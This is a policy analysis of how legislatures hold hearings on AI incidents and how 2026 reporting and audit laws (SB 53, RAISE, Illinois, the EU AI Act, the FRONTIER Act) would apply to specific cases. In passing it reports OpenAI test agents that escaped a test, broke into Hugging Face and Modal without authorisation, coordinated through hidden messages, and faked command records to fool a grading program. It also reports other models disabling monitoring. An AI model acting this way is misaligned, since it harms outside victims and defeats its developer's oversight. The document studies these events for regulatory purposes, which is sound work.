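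For an incident like the one in July, a committee should ask at least two people to testify: an executive with authority over testing and the manager who ran the response. Kwon, as chief strategy officer, was senior enough to apologise and make promises, but he is unlikely to have seen the June incident first-hand. The committee should interview junior staff in private, so that they don't have to appear on television because they recorded a concern.

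Outside experts are easier to get than executives, and they can explain a problem without defending a company. But they can't discuss failures they don't know about. The witnesses at the House cybersecurity subcommittee's hearing on 4 June came from Google, a security start-up and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (House Homeland Security Committee's *The AI Security Landscape*). OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages for three weeks by then, but no one from OpenAI was on the panel, and the members had no reason to suspect it was happening.

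A committee chair can reduce this risk by asking every large developer in writing, before a general hearing, whether any of its models has recently accessed a system without authorisation. A developer might not know or might not answer, but it would find a false denial hard to explain later.

### Open or closed, before or after the documents

Casar and his colleagues asked for open hearings, and Sarah Hanson-Young, the chair of the Australian Senate inquiry, said that "this can't all be done behind closed doors". They were right that hearings on managers' decisions should be open. The public has an interest in why OpenAI restarted its tests, and the answer wouldn't help a hacker. But unpatched flaws and the details of a victim's network belong in a closed session.

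A committee can hold closed and open sessions on the same day. In March 2025, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Mike Rounds heard from military cyber experts in private before questioning other witnesses about AI in public (U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-107*). Holding the closed session first helps members learn which subjects to avoid in public. It also makes it harder for a witness to avoid an embarrassing subject by claiming it is too sensitive to discuss.

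Lawmakers should usually get documents before they question a company's witnesses. Hawley did not wait for OpenAI's answers, but this mattered less because OpenAI sent no witness. The timing mattered more in Australia, where the government released its emails about the Medicare incident on 23 November, nearly seven weeks after Kwon testified, at the request of Senator Fatima Payman.

In those emails, a security official at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the incident without the government's consent. With the emails, committee members could have asked Kwon whether OpenAI had agreed, and the official why he wanted that agreement.

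A committee that waits for every document may never hold a hearing. The Australian committee had to report by 30 November, and public interest fades much sooner than that. An early hearing also commits the company to an account that later documents may contradict. A chair with enough time could hear outside experts early and the company later, but a chair with only one date should question the company early and reserve the right to recall it.

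### Signs of a poor hearing

Near the end of Kwon's testimony, opposition member Andrew Hastie invited him to give Australian parents and workers a 60-second "elevator pitch" for AI. Kwon talked about scientific breakthroughs and climate change. He could have said the same thing in an advertisement, and the committee had only one morning or afternoon to question him, though there may be a good political reason to ask a company what the public gains from its product.

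A hearing has also gone wrong when members spend their time debating each other. The senators had an interesting exchange about China, but none of the witnesses was there as an expert on China. Another bad sign is a panel that covers too many subjects for anyone to follow up on them. The September hearing ranged from message boards to water utilities to liability law, each of which could have filled an afternoon.

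The clearest test of a hearing is whether staff can afterwards list the facts that the committee did not know that morning, and the questions that witnesses promised to answer later, each with a date. By this standard the Sydney hearing did better than the one in Washington, mainly because the company attended. Hawley's hearing was still worth holding, because it put Painter's findings on the public record and drew a striking answer from Hobbhahn. But his main question, why OpenAI carried on testing, was no closer to an answer than it had been three weeks earlier.

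### Hassan's plans for January

Maggie Hassan told reporters that one of her first hearings as chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee would cover the risks of AI and ways to make it safer, according to CBS News. If an executive declines an invitation to testify, she won't need Republican consent for a subpoena.

Hassan also already has her main document, the GAO's 61-page report on the four chatbots. Based on that report, the relevant witnesses would be the people at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI who are responsible for safeguards and for reviewing suspended accounts. They probably can't explain why OpenAI restarted its tests in July. If Hassan wants to examine both subjects, she should hold two hearings, because four chief executives on a single panel could all talk about the industry in general without having to explain a particular decision.

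Hawley's subcommittee is part of the committee that Hassan will lead, so her staff should be able to read whatever OpenAI sent him. They could first check which of his 16 questions remain unanswered, then send those to OpenAI in the full committee's name before choosing a hearing date.

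## Turning an incident into reporting and audit law

In 2026 lawmakers usually learned of an incident because a company decided to tell the public. Incident laws require companies to report instead. California and the EU already have such laws in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. But the state laws define an incident narrowly. Even if all three had been in force in July, OpenAI probably would not have had to tell the states about the Hugging Face attack when the company discovered it.

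### What counts as an incident

The three states share a definition that comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). A critical safety incident is any of these events:

- Someone gets into, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
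- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

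Under this definition, Anthropic would not have to report the theft of Claude's weights unless the theft led to an injury or a catastrophe. By then, a warning would have lost much of its value. The law's whistleblower section uses a slightly broader definition that also covers thefts of weights that damage property, but that definition does not govern what companies must report.

A high threshold keeps the number of reports manageable. A state office that received reports on all the tens of thousands of episodes that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly examining might miss the serious ones. But requiring physical injury is a poor way to identify serious episodes, because the most common harm so far has been to other people's computer systems.

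The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), which rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, lists the same four events. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text than the one the governor signed in July 2026, also lists them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as an emerging common model.

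The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets reporting deadlines and adds serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model to the incidents covered. The cybersecurity category fits the events of 2026 better than anything in the state laws.

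### Tests and internal use

The state reporting duties cover unreleased models as well as released ones. A law limited to released products would have missed the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A report must state whether the incident involved internal use. Large developers must also send the state, normally every three months, summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

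The exception for tests applies only to deception, and only when the developer designed the test to provoke it. OpenAI designed its July test to measure hacking, so it would have had trouble using the exception to excuse models that deceived the company. A developer could still argue about what a test was for, but lawmakers could settle this by requiring the developer to write down the purpose before the test begins.

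The EU has a larger gap because the AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. An unreleased prototype could therefore cause serious damage without clearly falling under the Act.

### Who hears about it, and when

California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York allows 72 hours, and the clock can start before the developer is certain, once it knows enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only definite incidents, but legislative leaders negotiated the stricter terms. All three states also require developers to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses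 an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

The "reasonable belief" rule may matter more than the number of hours allowed for reporting. OpenAI said it reported the Medicare access late because it wanted more of the facts first. Under New York's rule, that would not justify a delay if the incident met the definition. But neither rule helps when a company is slow to notice an incident, because the reporting period would not have started until OpenAI found the access.

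Fast reports will also contain mistakes, as Anthropic's first analysis of its test incidents did. Under the state laws, a developer "may" file an amended report. A legislature could change "may" to "must", so that a company has to correct its first account if it learns the account was wrong.

These reports go to the government, and the reporting sections don't require anyone to warn the victim. This is a serious omission, since victims may not notice an attack themselves. Other laws, such as those on breaches of personal data, may require a warning in some cases.

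### Publication and penalties

The public will learn very little from the reports. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only anonymised totals once a year. The first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It may well contain few incidents, but that would reflect the narrow definition of an incident more than the safety of the models. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

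California's attorney general and its Office of Emergency Services may send individual incident reports to the state legislature or the federal government, after considering risks to trade secrets and security. A committee that wants a report should ask them as well as the company.

California's maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million. It applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so even the smallest of them would lose at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report but face no penalty under that section. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), and Illinois uses the same amounts. Bad publicity could easily cost a large company more than any of these fines. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose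 models much more, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The bills in Congress

The most developed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with two more members from each party. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, dates its introduction to 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted the attack. The timing was a coincidence, because the sponsors had published the core of the bill in June as part of a 269-page draft.

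The bill keeps the states' four types of incident but removes the injury requirement from two of them, so any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights or "loss of control" of the model would count. A developer would have to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had occurred. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports too. The maximum penalty is again $1 million, but each day counts as a separate violation, so a month's delay could cost about $30 million.

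The bill does not define "loss of control", so a company could argue that it never lost control of a model it could have switched off at any time. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking power as narrow, and the three rules the bill requires within 180 days do not include a definition of the term. Congress should probably define it in the bill.

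The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. Developers that released a system without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill concentrates on testing before release, whereas the FRONTIER Act also covers what happens when a test goes wrong.

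Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has proposed two narrower bills. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* would require certain developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce. The other, proposed with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that could cause catastrophic harm, according to CFO Dive.

| Text | What developers must report | Deadline and recipient | Status in December 2026 |
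|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Four events, most of which require injury or catastrophe | 15 days from discovery, to the Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | The same four events | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | The same four events | 72 hours from a reasonable belief, to the state emergency agency and the attorney general | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits begin in 2028 |
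| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, to the EU's AI Office | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | The same four events, without the injury requirements | 72 hours from a reasonable belief, to the Under Secretary of Commerce | Not passed; lapses on 3 January 2027 |
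| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Centres on testing before release | No comparable incident deadline | Not passed; lapses on 3 January 2027 |

### Testing the texts on the Claude Code leak

Anthropic would not have had to report the leak of 31 March under any of these texts. The source code of Claude Code is not model weights, so even the FRONTIER Act's broad rule on weights doesn't cover the leak. Nobody was hurt, and no model escaped or deceived anyone. The EU code's category of cybersecurity breaches doesn't apply either, because Anthropic published the file itself and Claude was not involved in a breach. If the leak had qualified in California, Anthropic would have had until 15 April to report it, and millions of people had seen posts about it by then.

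This result should not trouble lawmakers. The leak was public within hours and mainly harmed Anthropic. A duty to report every packaging mistake would create a lot of paperwork without improving safety much. An auditor would be better placed than an emergency office to find out why Claude Code leaked twice. But the audits in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act concern the company's rules on catastrophic risk, so an auditor might not look at how the company releases a programming tool.

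### Testing them on the Hugging Face attack

On 20 July, OpenAI linked its models to the attack, so the deadlines in the table below run from that date. By the next day it knew of the break-in, but not of any death, injury or billion-dollar loss. That rules out three of California's four reportable events, unless a court reads "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" to include smaller harms, which seems a strained reading.

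Deception is the only remaining ground for a duty to report. Breaking out through a flaw in a package service does not obviously count as deceiving OpenAI. The faked command records that outside investigators found in mid-August are stronger evidence, but the agents seem to have aimed them mostly at a grading program. California would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. On 21 July OpenAI probably had no duty to report, but it might have acquired one during August.

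The result would have been the same under New York and Illinois law, because both states use the same definition. Their shorter deadlines apply only to events that meet it.

The attack would almost certainly have been reportable under the FRONTIER Act. Models that leave a test and attack another company for three days are out of control in the ordinary sense, although OpenAI could have raised the argument about the off switch.

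The result under EU law depends on the model. The prototype had never gone on the market, so the Act may not have covered it, but GPT‑5.6 Sol also took part in the attack. If OpenAI was already offering that model in the EU, it had five days under the code to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

| Text | Was the leak reportable? | Was the attack reportable, as known on 21 July? | Deadline for the attack, if it counted |
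|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | Probably not | 4 August |
| New York, if in force | No | Probably not | 23 July |
| Illinois, if in force | No | Probably not | 23 July |
| EU Act and code | No | Probably, because of GPT‑5.6 Sol | 25 July |
| FRONTIER Act, if in force | No | Almost certainly | 23 July |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, if in force | No | Not under its rules on release | None |

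The FRONTIER Act might have led to a report before the attack. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident, and its staff blocked a route that agents had used. If they understood that the agents had reached the internet without permission, and if that counts as loss of control, the 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, the day before an agent broke into an application on Modal and three days before the main attack on Hugging Face began. A federal official who read the report might not have acted in time, but could at least have asked why OpenAI was about to resume its tests.

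### A better trigger

A legislature could avoid most of these arguments by defining a reportable incident by what the model did instead of the injury it caused. A developer would have to report whenever one of its models, in training, testing or use, got into someone else's computer system without permission or disabled the developer's monitoring. That would cover the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's test incidents, the Medicare access and OpenAI's October monitoring failures, but not the Claude Code leak.

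Such a rule would generate many more reports. To keep the urgent ones visible, the 72-hour deadline could apply only when a model reached an outsider's system, and developers could report the rest in the quarterly summaries that the state laws already provide for. The law should also require the developer to notify the affected outsider by the same deadline.

### Should audits be mandatory?

A reporting duty depends on companies noticing and admitting their own failures. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions to enforce its law. The group wrote this eight months before the attack. Blumenthal told OpenAI in September that the episode showed the need for "vigorous, mandatory independent auditing", and cited his bill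 with Hawley.

Illinois is the first state to require audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report.

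These auditors will mainly check whether a company follows its own published framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. An annual audit might also happen long after a problem like OpenAI's, which developed over a few weeks.

The FRONTIER Act is meant to solve both problems for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A federally licensed assessor would have to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, including for internal use, and report at least every six months. The assessor could demand records and staff interviews, and would have to disclose any limit the company placed on its access. METR and Redwood had no such right to investigate managers' decisions in August.

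The bill treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody can measure either well, and a company confident that its model will cure diseases could justify almost any risk. There may also be a shortage of qualified assessors who don't depend on the industry for work. Developers' duty to hire an assessor would begin only a year after the government licensed one who could take on a client. If the Commerce Department first used its full 180 days to write the licensing rules, developers could have about 18 months from enactment before they had to hire anyone.

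Audits are still the best available remedy for the failures of 2026, because the most important unanswered questions are about what managers knew and decided. A clearer standard would make the assessors' judgments easier to defend.

### Strict liability

At the September hearing, Paul Ohm urged Congress to consider another approach, strict liability, for the gravest harms. Outsiders can rarely prove what went wrong inside a laboratory, so it would help victims a great deal if they didn't have to prove carelessness. Strict liability also doesn't require a regulator to predict which safeguard will matter. The incident laws offer victims little, because only the attorney general can seek the penalties in California and Illinois, and the Illinois law states that it creates no private right to sue.

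Like other penalties for incidents that companies discover themselves, strict liability discourages them from looking. It therefore works much better alongside a duty to search and to warn victims. It is also a weak deterrent against the worst disasters, because a company can't pay damages that exceed its assets.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the chief executives of Nvidia and the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord in September. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord largely consists of measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, though it leaves room for future regulation. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry.

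Self-policing has some advantages. Companies can start at once and can change their safeguards faster than Congress can amend a law. Some have also chosen to delay their own work without a legal order. OpenAI paused training in August, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that the company would delay the main training of a new model by at least six weeks.

But a company is least likely to follow a voluntary rule when doing so would set it back most. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests he could not easily accept a much longer delay alone. The accord also gives outsiders no way to enforce an auditor's advice. Trahan raised this objection in July, writing, "We can't run AI safety on the honor system," according to CFO Dive.

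### Should a federal law replace the state laws?

Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents the FRONTIER Act as a national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). According to BillTrack50, the bill would override state laws that impose new duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but preserve state powers to protect consumers and minors. The attorneys general who demanded information from OpenAI over the summer could therefore probably keep using their consumer laws.

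California, New York and Illinois have similar rules for incident reports so far. The rules use the same definition and differ mostly in deadlines and recipients. A single federal rule would still be simpler, and AI models cross state borders too easily for a state to regulate them alone. All three states have planned for a federal law. California and New York can let developers comply with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule instead of their own, and Illinois also requires the federal rule to include audits. Congress could therefore pass a rule that avoids duplicate reports without overriding state law.

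Overriding the states also carries a risk, because the office that would replace their laws does not exist yet. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a way to receive incident reports. If the state laws stopped applying on the day the bill passed, developers might have no one to report to for six months. The Under Secretary could also raise the bill's thresholds for size and computing power but not lower them, which would be a problem if dangerous models could be trained with less computing power.

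Preemption has been the most contentious part of the proposal. Roll Call reported that the June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over the idea. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Trump had already signed an order in December 2025 that aimed to override state AI laws, so Democrats may suspect that a federal standard will be used to weaken those laws. A reasonable compromise would let the state duties lapse only once the federal office was receiving reports under rules at least as strict.

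### What Amodei proposed

In an essay on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to require risk assessments, place outside evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government halt development of any model too powerful to contain easily. He also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The wait is meant to reduce the danger that AI systems improve themselves faster than people can check them.

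Evaluators who worked inside OpenAI might have heard about the agents' message board in May, long before METR and Redwood arrived. But people who spend months inside a company may come to see its problems as its managers do, especially if they hope to be hired there. Congress could reduce this risk by having someone other than the company choose and pay the evaluators, and by letting them report directly to a regulator.

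A power to halt development is more dangerous to grant. The Commerce Department gave no official explanation when it restricted Anthropic's models in June. An administration with a stronger power could use it to punish a company it disliked or help one it favoured. Amodei supports granting such a power anyway.

The FRONTIER Act would allow the Commerce Department to suspend or restrict a model only after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". This requirement offers some protection against abuse, and a time limit and quick court review would add more. But because the bill sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the department might not have been able to stop OpenAI's tests in July. A regulator may need a narrower power, such as the ability to suspend one test for a few days while it finds out what happened.

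The proposed waiting period would slow American developers but not Chinese ones. It would also be difficult to enforce, because AI models already help engineers write the code for their successors, and a regulator would have to decide how much help counts as training. Amodei's company, Anthropic, had sold shares to the public two weeks earlier, and a rule that slows every competitor equally would hurt it less than slowing down alone. That is a reason to examine his proposals closely, though it is also the usual argument for making such a rule law.

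### Where Congress stands in December 2026

Congress has passed none of these reporting or audit bills. The FRONTIER Act went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed it as pending before Energy and Commerce. Any bill that does not become law by 3 January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

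AP reported on 4 December that several AI bills and discussion drafts, some of them bipartisan, had circulated in recent weeks, but that lawmakers had not agreed on the main ideas. The leading proposals include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" that would let companies stop their systems after a breach. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, has gone much further, proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence. Lawmakers have not decided whether to override state laws or whether to create a new Senate committee for AI.

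The AI measures closest to becoming law are three bills on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Lawmakers are negotiating over the bills and may add them to defence legislation that must pass before the end of the year. As The Business Times describes them, none of the three deals with incidents or audits.

Democrats will decide from January which bills get hearings, but they can't pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump has objected to anything that might hinder the industry. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's legislative framework from March. That framework covers child protection, electricity costs, copyright, censorship and education, but not incident reporting.

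Public opinion may help them. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Nat Purser, whose institute supports audits for all frontier developers, told AP that she was more optimistic about a federal law than a year earlier.

A bill that dealt only with incident reports would probably be the easiest to pass, because it could leave state laws in place and postpone the argument over auditors' standards. Moran, a Republican, already sponsors the AI Incident Reporting Act, and other members could add the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline, a definition of loss of control and a duty to warn victims.
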